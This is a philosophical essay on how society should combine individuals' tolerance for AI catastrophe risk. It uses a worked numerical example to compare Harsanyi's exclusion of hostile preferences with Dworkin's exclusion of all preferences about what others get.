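# Whether only self-regarding risk tolerance should count when society decides how much AI catastrophe risk to accept

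## What a person's willingness to gamble on AI contains

Risk tolerance is the amount of danger a person will accept for a possible gain. Economists and philosophers ask how a society should combine its members' risk tolerances when a single choice exposes them all to the same danger. Advanced artificial intelligence has become a leading case because some of its developers expect it to cure most major diseases but also see a real chance that it kills everyone. A person's willingness to take that gamble may depend both on what they could gain or lose themselves and on what they want for other people. Writers on the subject disagree about whether society should count these wishes for others when it combines people's tolerances.

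The bargain became a subject of public debate in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Associated Press, 2026). Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

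Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) noted that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, some at effectively zero. Hubinger himself called the risk from existing models "low", GDN Online reported; he was worried about systems that improve themselves. Some critics suspected the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations, and Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* blamed the industry for the whole extinction story. Yet the estimate was not an outlier. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026) compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to extinction or something similarly severe.

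Estimating the probability of a catastrophe is separate from deciding what probability would make a launch unacceptable. Two people can agree that the probability is 10% and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Much of Coxon's complaint was about what probability is acceptable and who gets to decide. He called the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (Slack is an office chat program), as quoted in CTech's *Gambling with our lives*. The companies had told the public little about how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded AI developers' safety policies and found that none of them expressed risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. Almost every company scored below 10% on defining a tolerance at all, and the highest score was Meta's 22%.

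### One risk for everybody

A climber who accepts a one-in-ten chance of dying on a mountain accepts it for one person. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because people who distrust an aircraft can refuse to fly. Nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe on the scale that Hubinger described. It would kill people who accepted the risk along with those who objected and those who had never heard of the decision, so anyone who accepts the risk for themselves also accepts it for everyone else. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, wrote in *Full speed ahead* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has more influence than almost anyone on whether Häggström lives to 65.

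Refusing the gamble also affects other people. If cautious people get their way, patients who would gladly have taken the chance go without whatever cures a successful launch would have brought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has these patients in mind when he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The comparison is limited because a surgeon can ask each patient separately, whereas a decision about launching superintelligence applies to everyone.

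What an aggregator should count also depends on the difference between a shared risk and many separate ones. Suppose a million people each run an independent 10% risk of death. About 100,000 of them die. If they instead run a single 10% risk together, there is a 10% chance that they all die and a 90% chance that none do. Each person's chance of death and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases, so a person who cares only about their own survival has hardly any reason to prefer one to the other. Most people would see a great difference, mostly because they care about what happens to others, and the shared risk could leave no children, friends or later generations.

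### Adding people up

An aggregator is a person or institution that combines individual preferences into one social decision, such as a legislature, a regulator, or an economist with a model. Many aggregators in economic theory use a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's utilities into a single ranking of outcomes. A utility is a number that represents how strongly a person favours an outcome. West (2020), in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, explains the simplest such rule with a group of friends choosing a restaurant. Each friend scores every restaurant, and the group goes to the one with the highest total score.

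The economist John Harsanyi gave this rule its best-known defence in 1955. He assumed that each individual, and society as a whole, ranks risky options by expected utility (the utility of each possible result multiplied by its probability, then summed). He also assumed that if everybody is indifferent between two options, society is too. It follows that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, as Weymark (2013) explains in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*. If the weights are equal, the rule is simply to add up everyone's utilities.

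West's example shows why the premises imply that only total utility matters. It compares a world in which two people each have a utility of 1 with a coin toss that gives one of them 2 and the other 0. Each person's expected utility is 1 either way, so both are indifferent, and by Harsanyi's assumption society is indifferent too. If society is also indifferent to which person gets the 2, then a world with utilities of 2 and 0 must be as good as a world with 1 and 1.

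For a gamble on AI, the aggregator works out each person's expected utility and adds the results. The rule doesn't specify whose utilities to include. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of extinction risk, adds up the utilities of everyone born until the date of extinction, including people not yet alive today. Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't settle what the utilities should contain. If they are purely self-regarding, the sum is the same whether a million people face separate risks or one shared risk of the same size, because each person's own prospects are the same. If they include people's concern for one another, the two sums can differ.

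### The acceptable-risk threshold

Let B stand for what a person gains if the launch of a powerful AI succeeds, and D for what the same person loses if it ends in catastrophe. Both are amounts of utility, measured against how things would go for that person without the gamble. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the person has a chance of 1 − p of gaining B and a chance of p of losing D. The expected change is

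(1 − p)B − pD.

The gamble is worth taking when this is zero or more. Rearranging gives B ≥ p(B + D), and therefore

p ≤ B / (B + D).

The right-hand side is the acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the person still favours going ahead. The two numbers already reflect any dislike of risk. For example, someone for whom a second century of life would add little to the first has a smaller B than someone who longs for it.

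Three imaginary people will serve as a running example. Ann is gravely ill, so she has little to lose and much to gain from new medicine. Ben is in fair health and would be somewhat better off if all went well. Cal is young and content, and a catastrophe would take away nearly everything he has to look forward to. For now, the numbers cover only their self-regarding stakes, meaning what each stands to gain or lose in their own life.

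| | Gain if it succeeds (B) | Loss if it fails (D) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Ben | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Cal | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Sum | 12 | 18 | 40% |

The last row adds up the gains and losses of all three people. Together they gain 12 or lose 18, so the gamble is worth taking by this measure as long as p is at most 12/30, or 40%. At a risk of 30%, Ann expects to gain 6, while Ben expects to lose 1 and Cal to lose 2. The expected total is a gain of 3, so a decision based only on the total would be to launch, against the interests of two of the three people. A majority vote would allow a launch only at a risk of up to 20%, and a unanimity rule only up to 10%.

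All of this depends on the strong assumption that a unit of utility means the same for Ann as for Ben and Cal. Multiplying both of Ann's numbers by ten leaves her own threshold at 90%, because it depends only on the ratio of B to D, but raises the threshold of the sum from 40% to 77.5%. Dividing her numbers by ten lowers the sum's threshold to below 19%. Harsanyi believed that people can compare utilities by imagining themselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes and circumstances. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities drawn from choices under risk are not the kind of quantity needed to compare welfare, an argument that Weymark later formalized. The example assumes comparable utilities because the dispute over concern for others arises even when everyone agrees on the scale.

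In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of a gamble. He writes that it is a mistake to think of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the odds. He is right that p can change, but the threshold formula does not require it to be fixed, and some risk remains whenever a developer launches. His point does change what launching should be compared with. Compared with never launching, a 15% risk gives Ben an expected gain of 0.5. If a slower programme could bring the risk down to 5%, his expected gain would be 1.5, minus whatever he lost by waiting. He might accept a 15% risk if the alternative were never launching but refuse it if the alternative were to wait, whereas Ann might not live through the delay.

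### What goes into a stated tolerance

How large a chance of AI catastrophe a person would accept seldom depends only on their own prospects. Amodei is a useful example because his reasons for building AI are unusually well documented. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He also hopes AI will benefit humanity at large, and he fears that if careful developers hold back, authoritarian powers will have the technology instead. He thus weighs the danger against his own health, his family, strangers and a political ideal.

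The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own goods, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. The table sorts the likely contents of a stated risk tolerance by that distinction.

| Component | Example | External? |
|---|---|---|
| One's own prospects | Hoping for a cure, or fearing an early death | No |
| Care for kin | Wanting one's children to live | Yes |
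| Hopes or fears for future generations | Wanting humanity to continue | Yes |
| Moral or political ideals | Wanting democracies to build AI first | Yes |
| Profit and glory | Wanting the fortune or the fame | No, if the wish is for oneself |
| Hostility | Wanting enemies or rivals to suffer | Yes |
| Indifference to others | Giving their deaths no weight | No, since there is no preference to classify |

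Some of these distinctions blur in practice. A mother's wish for her son to live is external, but her wish for his company in her old age is partly about her own life. Political ideals can also be partly self-regarding, since a person who wants democracy to prevail usually wants to live in a democracy. Harsanyi used "personal" more broadly than Dworkin did, for any preference that is not a moral one, so he counted care for family and friends as personal.

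The desire for profit may be the most surprising part of a person's willingness to gamble. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion, and Samuel Marks, another of its researchers, said that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept building, as Nolan reported. Others may find it monstrous for an executive to risk everyone's life in the hope of a fortune, but that hope concerns the executive's own goods, so an aggregator who removes only external preferences has no ground for removing it. The same is true of wanting the glory of building superintelligence, but wanting a particular rival to fail is an external preference. Even people who object to the race can have a financial stake in it. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before they would have vested, but he still held equity in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop*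 (2026).

Indifference to others affects a sum of people's preferences differently from hostility, though the two are easy to confuse. A hostile person values harm to others, and an aggregator can in principle identify that value and filter it out. An indifferent person places no value on what happens to others, so there is nothing to filter out, and their risk tolerance is counted unchanged even though it ignores eight billion other people.

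We can't recover any of these ingredients from the number a person reports. Someone who says "50%" may have a B of 5 and a D of 5, all of it self-regarding. Another person may have Ann's own stakes, a B of 9 and a D of 1, plus a dread of losing her grandchildren that adds 8 to the loss. Her threshold is then 9/18, also 50%. An aggregator who wants to leave out concern for others would treat these two people very differently, but would first have to find out which was which.

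There are four positions on how society should aggregate people's preferences. Harsanyi would exclude only antisocial preferences, those rooted in sadism, envy, resentment or malice, and add up the rest. Dworkin would exclude every external preference, whether loving or hateful. The most inclusive welfarists would count everything a person cares about, whoever it concerns. Consent theorists deny that any sum of preferences can justify putting people's lives at risk without their agreement.

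## Harsanyi's view: leave out only hostile preferences

Harsanyi made his case for excluding only hostile preferences in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour", a 1977 essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. In it he defends preference utilitarianism, which holds that the best social choice is the one that most satisfies people's preferences overall. Nineteenth-century utilitarians had instead added up pleasure and pain. Harsanyi objected that people often want something other than a feeling of their own. For example, someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased.

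Harsanyi starts from a principle he called preference autonomy. In deciding what is good for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". An aggregator who follows this principle can't give less weight to Ann's longing for a cure on the ground that a wiser patient would have accepted her illness.

The principle also helps to explain why Harsanyi counted attitudes to risk in the sum. Critics, including Rawls, had complained that utilities inferred from gambles merely measure how much people like gambling, which is morally irrelevant. Harsanyi replied that a willingness to gamble shows how badly somebody wants a thing. A man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must value the prize at least a thousand times as much as the stake, perhaps because he needs a deposit for a car. Someone who risks their life to escape a despotic government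 and attend a university shows how much they want an education, and Harsanyi saw nothing wrong with giving that wish a high social priority. Ann's 90% threshold is evidence of the same kind, since it implies that she values success nine times as much as what she would lose. But the would-be student risked only their own life, so the example gives no reason to think that the same boldness deserves priority when everybody else is also at risk.

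### True preferences and personal preferences

Harsanyi distinguished between manifest and true preferences. A person's behaviour reveals their manifest preferences, which may rest on factual mistakes, careless logic or a passing emotion. Their true preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi included only true preferences in social utility, his term for the total that society should maximise. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, a paper from the early 1990s, he renamed them "informed" preferences and gave the example of a man with pneumonia who asks for a drug that won't work on it. Because the man wants to get well, his informed preference is for the drug that works.

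Harsanyi also separated personal preferences, which favour some people over others, from moral preferences, which by definition give everyone's interests the same weight. He counted care for family and friends as personal. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because it has made him rich is also expressing a personal preference. To form a moral one, he would have to choose between capitalism and socialism as if he had an equal chance of occupying any position in either society.

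The total includes only personal preferences. A moral preference is a person's judgement of what is best after counting everybody's interests, so it is an alternative to the aggregator's answer and can't also be one of the inputs. In the running example, a launch at a 30% risk has a total expected gain of 3. Someone with an equal chance of being Ann, Ben or Cal would expect to gain a third of that, or 1, and would therefore favour the launch.

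Harsanyi would treat the same stated wish differently depending on the motive behind it. Suppose a man would accept more danger so that democracies build powerful AI before dictatorships do. If he reached that view by weighing everyone's interests equally, it is a moral preference, and Harsanyi would leave it out of the sum. If he is attached to his own country and wants his compatriots to be safe, it is a personal preference, and Harsanyi would count it. If he wants to see a foreign people humiliated, Harsanyi would also exclude the preference, but because it is hostile.

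### Why ill will drops out

A sadist can be well informed, careful and calm, so the true-preferences test alone can't keep sadism out of the total. Harsanyi accepted this and added a further rule excluding "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice".

Harsanyi held that every moral commitment to others rests on general goodwill and human sympathy. Goodwill towards one person, X, gives others a reason to help X get what X wants. But if X wants to hurt Y out of sheer malice, no amount of goodwill towards X can oblige anyone to help, so the wish has no claim to be counted in social utility. X stays in the moral community, though "not with his whole personality". His hostile preferences are excluded, but his wishes for food, health and company count as much as anyone else's.

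A critic can accept almost all of this and still say that goodwill towards X gives a small reason to please him, though concern for Y nearly always outweighs it. The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart held roughly this view. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Chang (2000) says Smart believed that no pleasure is bad in itself and that people recoil from sadists because sadists invariably do harm. Harsanyi needs the stronger claim that malice carries no weight at all. His best argument for it is that malice is the opposite of goodwill, the attitude on which his whole theory rests. An observer moved only by goodwill can sympathise with a hungry man's wish to eat, but has no basis for sharing a wish that somebody suffer.

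The disagreement matters when many people hold hostile preferences. Suppose that persecution takes 100 units of utility from one victim and gives each persecutor 1. If the aggregator counts everything, 101 persecutors are enough to justify it. If malice counts at a tenth of its strength, 1,001 are enough. If malice counts for nothing, no number of persecutors can justify it. Chang gives this as a reason to exclude objectionable preferences entirely instead of discounting them.

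In his book *Rational Behavior and Bargaining Equilibrium in Games and Social Situations*, also from 1977, Harsanyi called what remains of a person's utility after hostile preferences are removed a "censored utility function". The book also describes a "corrected utility function", which fixes factual mistakes. He defended the correction on the ground that the person would probably approve of it, since most people would want an error fixed if they were told that their preferences might rest on it and how it could harm them. A sadist might not approve of censorship, even if he is fully informed. Preference autonomy therefore does not support the censored function, and the case for it depends entirely on the argument from goodwill.

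### Hatred and indifference in the AI gamble

The filter works as intended on someone who wants rivals destroyed. Suppose Ben hates a neighbouring nation so much that its destruction would console him even in a catastrophe that killed him. If the consolation is worth 5, his loss falls from 8 to 3 and his threshold rises from 20% to 40%. The threshold for the summed utilities of Ann, Ben and Cal rises from 40% to 48%. Censoring Ben's utility removes the 5 and restores the earlier figures.

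| | Gain (B) | Loss (D) | Threshold before censoring | Threshold after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, own stakes only | 2 | 8 | 20% | 20% |
| Ben, consoled by a rival nation's destruction | 2 | 3 | 40% | 20% |
| Ann, dreading the loss of her grandchildren | 9 | 9 | 50% | 50% |
| Ann, indifferent to everyone else | 9 | 1 | 90% | 90% |

The indifferent Ann has no hostile preferences to exclude, so her full risk tolerance counts and society's threshold stays at 40%. If she had dreaded losing her grandchildren, Harsanyi's 1977 view would have counted that dread as a personal preference, and the threshold would have been about 32%. Her indifference therefore leads society to accept more risk, although it is not among the antisocial motives Harsanyi lists.

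The total includes Ben's loss of 8 and Cal's loss of 9 whatever Ann feels about them, so the other deaths still count. Because she is indifferent, she adds nothing to the total on their behalf.

### Could recklessness count as ill will?

A person who would risk eight billion lives for a cure may still seem to belong in the same class as one who hates. Harsanyi's theory gives this view some support, because it rests moral claims on general goodwill, and a complete lack of goodwill seems nearly as foreign to the theory as ill will. The legal scholar Paul Brest, whose work on racial discrimination Chang discusses, made a similar comparison. He argued that decisions reflecting selective sympathy and indifference, such as an unconscious failure to give a minority the care one gives one's own group, are unfair in the same way as openly hostile decisions, because both break the Golden Rule.

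Harsanyi also left open the possibility of excluding more than hostile preferences. In a note to the 1977 essay, he mentioned the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who thought that people have a duty to respect only one another's legitimate interests. Excluding malice would then be a special case of excluding illegitimate interests. Nelson gave no clear formal criterion for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones. Harsanyi thought that a satisfactory criterion would be a major advance, but he left the problem for another occasion. Someone could propose that an interest is illegitimate when pursuing it exposes others to grave danger for one's own benefit.

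The difficulty with that proposal is deciding what to delete. The indifferent Ann would be just as glad to take a cure that endangers no one, because harm to others is only a side effect of what she wants. The hateful Ben wants the harm itself, so he would not get what he wanted in a future where his neighbours flourish. Ann's wish to recover is the same as that of a compassionate patient with the same disease, so an aggregator who deleted it would be denying her claim to medicine because of a defect in her character. Chang draws a related distinction between inherently discriminatory preferences and self-regarding tastes that happen to favour some people over others. For instance, a public taste for novels benefits people with literary talent, but that is no reason to ignore it.

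The aggregator might instead leave Ann's wish alone and add the concern for others that she ought to have. This would violate preference autonomy. Harsanyi called it a morally unacceptable imposition to ask a competent adult to live by other people's preferences and value judgements, and he saw no rational ground for defining someone's interests by them. Crediting Ann with concern she doesn't feel would define her interests by other people's values.

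Treating recklessness as ill will therefore looks like a mistake within Harsanyi's theory, but the theory can deal with recklessness through moral rules. Harsanyi was a rule utilitarian who judged acts by moral rules, and judged the rules by how much social utility would result if everybody followed them. He argued that a society does better with rights and obligations that people may not break for expediency, except in extreme emergencies. A rule against endangering strangers for private gain could bind Ann whatever her utility function contains. But the aggregator chooses the rules by adding up utilities, and Ann's appetite for risk counts in that sum too, so the protection is less firm than it sounds. Philosophers who want to protect Ben and Cal by requiring their consent don't depend on that sum.

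### Tolerance that rests on false beliefs

Suppose that Ben, now without his hatred, supports a launch because he believes the risk is 5%, which would give him an expected gain of 1.5. If the risk is actually 30%, he has an expected loss of 1. His support is then a manifest preference based on an error, and he counts as an opponent under the true-preferences test.

His threshold, however, is 20% in either case, because the formula B / (B + D) doesn't contain the actual probability of catastrophe. A false belief about the odds distorts a vote for or against launching, but it need not distort an answer about how much risk would be too much. Mistakes about the stakes do change the threshold. Suppose Ann expects a cure within a year, but the real wait would be thirty years. Correcting her mistake reduces her B from 9 to 1, which lowers her threshold from 90% to 50%. Under the test, the aggregator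 must use the lower figure.

Someone must also decide what the facts are before applying the test. Harsanyi admitted that a judge has no direct access to correct information and must rely on the best available, which may contain errors. When the judge estimates how another person's future will go, the probabilities must also be the judge's own. Two honest aggregators can therefore attribute opposite preferences to the same man. Cal's threshold is 10%. An aggregator who puts the risk at 5%, the typical answer in the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, will calculate that Cal has an expected gain of 0.5 and count him in favour. An aggregator who puts it at 15% will calculate an expected loss of 0.5 and count him against. Neither result changes if Cal himself is terrified and thinks the risk is 50%. Correcting beliefs can thus turn objectors into supporters as easily as the reverse,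 and where experts disagree as widely as they do about AI, the aggregator's own estimate may decide the result.

Harsanyi would also discard preferences that people only pretend to have, or have talked themselves into, because they seem fashionable or sophisticated. A young engineer who claims a 50% tolerance because his colleagues admire boldness may not have that preference. But this would not rule out genuine indifference. Harsanyi argued that once people share the same correct information, any remaining differences in their preferences must come from their attitudes, which are formed by temperament, experience and social influence. The indifferent Ann could know exactly how many people a catastrophe would kill and still not mind.

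### Harsanyi's later position

Harsanyi later gave up the view that only hostile preferences should be excluded. In *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988), a chapter in a volume on the philosopher R. M. Hare, he endorsed Dworkin's claim that the nature of utilitarian ethics suggests excluding all external preferences, including benevolent ones. He had probably reached this view a little earlier, since he restates it in his paper from the 1990s and refers the reader to *Individual Utilities and Utilitarian Ethics* (1986).

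In the 1988 chapter, in a passage that Chang quotes, Harsanyi observed that if Nazis outnumber Jews by a large enough ratio, a utilitarian who counts every preference must conclude that the best policy is to kill all the Jews. Hare thought the necessary ratio was close to fantasy, but Harsanyi did not want the wrongness of genocide to depend on how many people were on each side.

The case is decisive against counting hatred, but the 1977 filter already excluded hatred, and the case gives no reason to exclude love as well. Favouritism without malice provides a better argument for the wider exclusion. Chang imagines a white man who is pleased when black people succeed and still more pleased when other whites do. He wishes nobody ill, so the censored utility function counts his preference in full, and if enough people share it, public policy will favour whites. The 1977 filter would likewise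 count the preferences of citizens who cared warmly about their own nation's patients and hardly at all about the foreigners whom an AI launch would also endanger.

Harsanyi still insisted that parents who make sacrifices for their children act mainly for the children's sake, and he kept concern for others in a person's own utility. He removed it only when computing social utility. This excludes the dread that made one version of Ann more cautious than the other, so in the social calculation the grandmother who loves her family has the same 90% threshold as the woman who cares for nobody.

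## Dworkin's view: leave out every preference about what others get

Dworkin argued for the wider exclusion about a decade before Harsanyi endorsed it, while writing about law school admissions. In 1945 the University of Texas rejected a black applicant named Sweatt because state law reserved its law school for whites. In the early 1970s the University of Washington rejected DeFunis, a Jewish applicant whose grades and test scores would have won him a place if he had belonged to one of several favoured minorities. Dworkin wanted to explain how a liberal could condemn the first decision and defend the second. The New York Review of Books published his answer in 1976, and he included it in *Taking Rights Seriously* the following year.

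The easiest way to defend Washington's policy is to say that its benefits to the community outweighed the loss to applicants like DeFunis, but officials in Texas could have defended segregation the same way. They might have calculated that local firms needed white lawyers and would not hire black ones, or that former students would stop giving money if the school admitted Sweatt. Dworkin thought such calculations could well have been accurate in postwar Texas. To show that segregation was still wrong, he had to find a fault in how the officials added up people's preferences.

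Dworkin found it in the officials' failure to separate personal preferences, which are for one's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant might favour segregation both because it improves his own chances of a place, a personal preference, and because he despises black people, an external one. Although he holds these as a single opinion, an aggregator who follows Dworkin tries to count only the part that concerns his own chances. That part counts even though satisfying it would harm black applicants, because he wants the place for himself and their exclusion is only a means to it.

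### Why affection should not tip the balance

Dworkin's first argument starts from the appeal of adding up preferences, which is that nobody's taste counts for less because the neighbours look down on it. If a town can afford a swimming pool or a theatre but not both, a utilitarian asks how many people want each and how badly.

That changes once officials count external preferences too. Suppose many healthy citizens believe that scarce medicine should go to white patients before black patients who need it more. If officials count this belief as a preference, black patients will get less medicine because other people think less of them. Dworkin believed that kindness can distort the result in a similar way. People who never swim may support the pool because they admire athletes. The swimmers then benefit from both their own wishes and their admirers' wishes, which Dworkin called "a form of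 double counting". The theatregoers may lose only because they have no admirers, and they can't easily gain any.

The same thing can happen with a launch of powerful AI. When only self-regarding stakes count, the combined threshold for Ann, Ben and Cal is 40%. Suppose Ben is so fond of Ann that her cure would be worth an extra 6 to him. The combined gain rises from 12 to 18, the combined loss stays at 18, and the threshold rises to 50%. At a risk of 45%, the launch would now go ahead, and Cal would have to face the gamble only because Ben likes Ann.

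Cal can't complain merely because he loses. Dworkin distinguished a right to equal treatment, meaning an equal share of something, from a right to treatment as an equal, meaning equal concern. A parent with one dose of a drug doesn't show equal concern by tossing a coin between a dying child and one who is only uncomfortable. So people treated as equals may still lose to others with more at stake. Cal's complaint is that Ann's stake is the same in both cases, yet whether he loses depends on how much somebody else cares about her.

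### Sarah and the Nazi

In *A Matter of Principle* (1985), which reprints his 1981 essay on pornography, Dworkin gave a second argument. He imagined a community where many people love a woman named Sarah and want her preferences to count double. A constitution that gave Sarah double weight would be plainly unfair. But if officials weigh everyone's preferences equally, including the wish that Sarah's count double, she will still end up with much more than she otherwise would.

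Dworkin then considered a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. A utilitarian can be neutral between poetry and push-pin, a simple game, since nothing in the theory of justice favours people who like one over people who like the other. But the utilitarian can't be neutral about the Nazi's demand, because the whole case for adding up preferences is that everybody's count equally, and the Nazi denies this. An official who accepts that case has a duty to oppose the Nazi's theory, so the official can't also have a duty to satisfy the Nazi's preference as energetically as a taste for poetry.

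A utilitarian might reply that only the Nazi's disappointment counts, and that giving it weight does not endorse his theory. Dworkin thought this reply failed because it treats the Nazi as entitled to the political system he wants, which a utilitarian must deny. He allowed that utilitarians could avoid the objection in one way, by presenting utilitarianism as a modest procedure for choosing a constitution, with Nazism among the candidates. But they would then no longer be offering it as a full theory of justice.

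Critics have doubted that there is a contradiction. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (*Utilitas*, 1994) argues that if the Nazi's preference were counted and won, the justification for his victory would be that it satisfied more preferences, so the procedure would have undercut his claim that his theory is true. Chang also thinks "contradiction" may be too strong. A utilitarian can try to persuade people to give up a false theory and still give weight to their wishes while they believe it.

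A weaker version of the argument survives. According to *External Preferences and Liberal Equality*, a utilitarian who gives Sarah's preferences double value is morally inconsistent, regardless of how this affects the calculation. Chang adds that a utilitarian who counts political preferences becomes partly a pollster, sacrificing some people's interests to satisfy popular views that the utilitarian believes to be false. Both objections have force for someone who values utilitarianism because it treats people as equals, but much less for someone who thinks satisfied preferences are good wherever they occur, or who derives utilitarianism from what self-interested people would choose if they did not know who they were. Those choosers would have reason to want all their preferences satisfied, including those about others.

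The second argument also applies to fewer preferences than the first. Dworkin used it against the preferences of people who simply adore Sarah as well as those who have a theory that she deserves more. But as Chang points out, affection need not involve any theory. A man who loves his daughter more than other children isn't claiming that the state should give her more weight, so his love doesn't compete with utilitarianism the way Nazism does. If an aggregator leaves his love out, the reason has to be that love is partial, which is the first argument again.

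### Undercounting and half counting

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the charge of double counting in "Between Utility and Rights", a 1979 essay that Nino (1992) reprinted in the collection *Rights*. Real double counting, Hart wrote, would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. In the swimming pool example, the swimmer's preference counts once, and so does that of a neighbour who doesn't swim but wants the swimmer to have a pool. Ignoring the neighbour's preference would be "undercounting", and presumably just as bad. The legal scholar C. Edwin Baker made a similar objection in a 1978 passage that Chang quotes, calling the exclusion of such preferences "half counting" and arguing that it favours people who have only personal preferences.

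Dworkin replied that the phrase "double counting" was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it", and he did not insist on it. He also argued that Hart was treating preferences as if they were votes. Someone who votes for Sarah's success has used up their vote, so if officials discard it, that person has had no say. But wishing for Sarah's success doesn't reduce the weight of a person's other wishes, so if an aggregator removes that wish, their personal preferences still count in full.

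Whether this reply works depends on how the aggregator measures preferences. The loving Ann has a gain of 9 and a loss of 9. Removing her dread of losing her grandchildren leaves a gain of 9 and a loss of 1, the same as for the Ann who cares about nobody. But suppose the aggregator first scales each person's gain and loss to add up to 10, so that everybody has equal influence. The loving Ann's figures become 5 and 5, and removing the dread leaves 5 and about 0.6. She would then have little more than half the influence of the Ann who cares about nobody, which is what Hart and Baker feared. The aggregator can avoid this by removing the external preferences before scaling.

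Hart also gave the example of Parliament legalising homosexual relationships between men in England in 1967. He thought that the disinterested support of heterosexual liberals might have decided the outcome, and he asked how counting their preferences could have treated anybody unequally. Dworkin answered that these liberals had argued that the old law was unjust, not that it should change because many people wanted it to, and that their case would have been just as good if hardly any heterosexuals had agreed.

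He had drawn the same distinction in July 1976, in a reply to readers' letters in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that external preferences are not bad in themselves and that nobody could be a liberal without some. The popularity of a welfare programme helps it to pass but does not justify it. A person who fears for future generations may therefore campaign and vote against an AI launch without violating Dworkin's principle. An official who hears the argument should ask whether future generations have a claim on us, rather than how many citizens feel strongly about them.

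Hart's deeper objection was that Dworkin had misidentified what is wrong with prejudice. On his view, when a majority suppresses a minority's way of life, the majority's preferences are objectionable because they deny people liberty and respect, not because they concern other people. Baker similarly wanted to exclude only external preferences that deny people's equal worth. Both proposals are close to Harsanyi's 1977 filter and share its difficulty with favouritism. Ben's fondness for Ann denies nobody's worth, but it is enough to expose Cal to a gamble he would otherwise have escaped. I think this is a good reason to exclude more preferences than Hart and Baker did, but only where concern for others is partial.

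### Filtering preferences before adding them up

The political theorist Robert Goodin described the general method in his 1986 essay "Laundering Preferences". Laundering preferences means applying input filters, which are rules that exclude certain classes of preference before the rest are added up. Harsanyi's censored utility function uses one such filter, and Dworkin's exclusion of external preferences is another.

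Goodin argued that the reasons for filtering preferences can lie in "the logic of the social decision process", as Chang reports. He was replying to the charge that a filter imposes its user's own morality on a process that should respect what people want. Deciding by adding up preferences already limits which preferences one can count. Suppose a returning officer finds a note on a ballot paper asking him to throw away a neighbour's vote. He can ignore it without judging the voter's politics, because his job is to count everybody's vote. Similarly, someone who adds up preferences and gives everyone's equal weight has a reason to disregard a preference that another person's preferences count for less.

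This reasoning clearly covers the Nazi and those who would double Sarah's weight. Chang extends it to affection that favours some people over others, since counting that affection would let partiality into the result. It is much harder to extend to goodwill towards everyone. A woman who wants all of humanity to survive, strangers as much as friends, is not asking the aggregator to depart from equality. Dworkin would leave her wish out because it is external, but the logic of aggregation gives him no obvious reason to. He would have to argue that including it counts some people twice, an objection he had declined to press. This gap is serious when the decision is about a shared risk of extinction, because the wish that humanity should survive is among the most common reasons for refusing the gamble.

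### Mixed motives and the role of rights

Leaving out external preferences requires identifying them, which Dworkin admitted in 1976 is sometimes impossible. A white student's wish for white classmates sounds personal because it concerns the company he keeps, but he may have it only because he looks down on black people. Dworkin called such preferences "parasitic" on external ones and held that counting them would be just as unfair. He concluded that where prejudice is widespread, it affects so many personal preferences that no utilitarian argument for disadvantaging the despised group can be fair.

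A ballot reveals even less than an interview, since it records what a voter supports but not why. Dworkin's remedy was to let the majority decide most questions but to protect in advance certain liberties, such as freedom of speech and sexual freedom, that a majority would probably take away because of what its members think of other people. He called these rights trumps because they defeat a policy even when it would satisfy more preferences overall. One of them is a person's right not to suffer a disadvantage because others think he deserves less or "care less for him than they do for other people".

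Such a right would forbid a government to justify an AI launch on the grounds that its voters care little about the foreigners it would endanger. But it would not protect Cal from Ann's wish to be cured. At a risk of 30%, the self-regarding stakes of the three are enough to favour a launch without counting any external preferences. Dworkin's right therefore does not apply, and Cal must face three times the risk he would accept.

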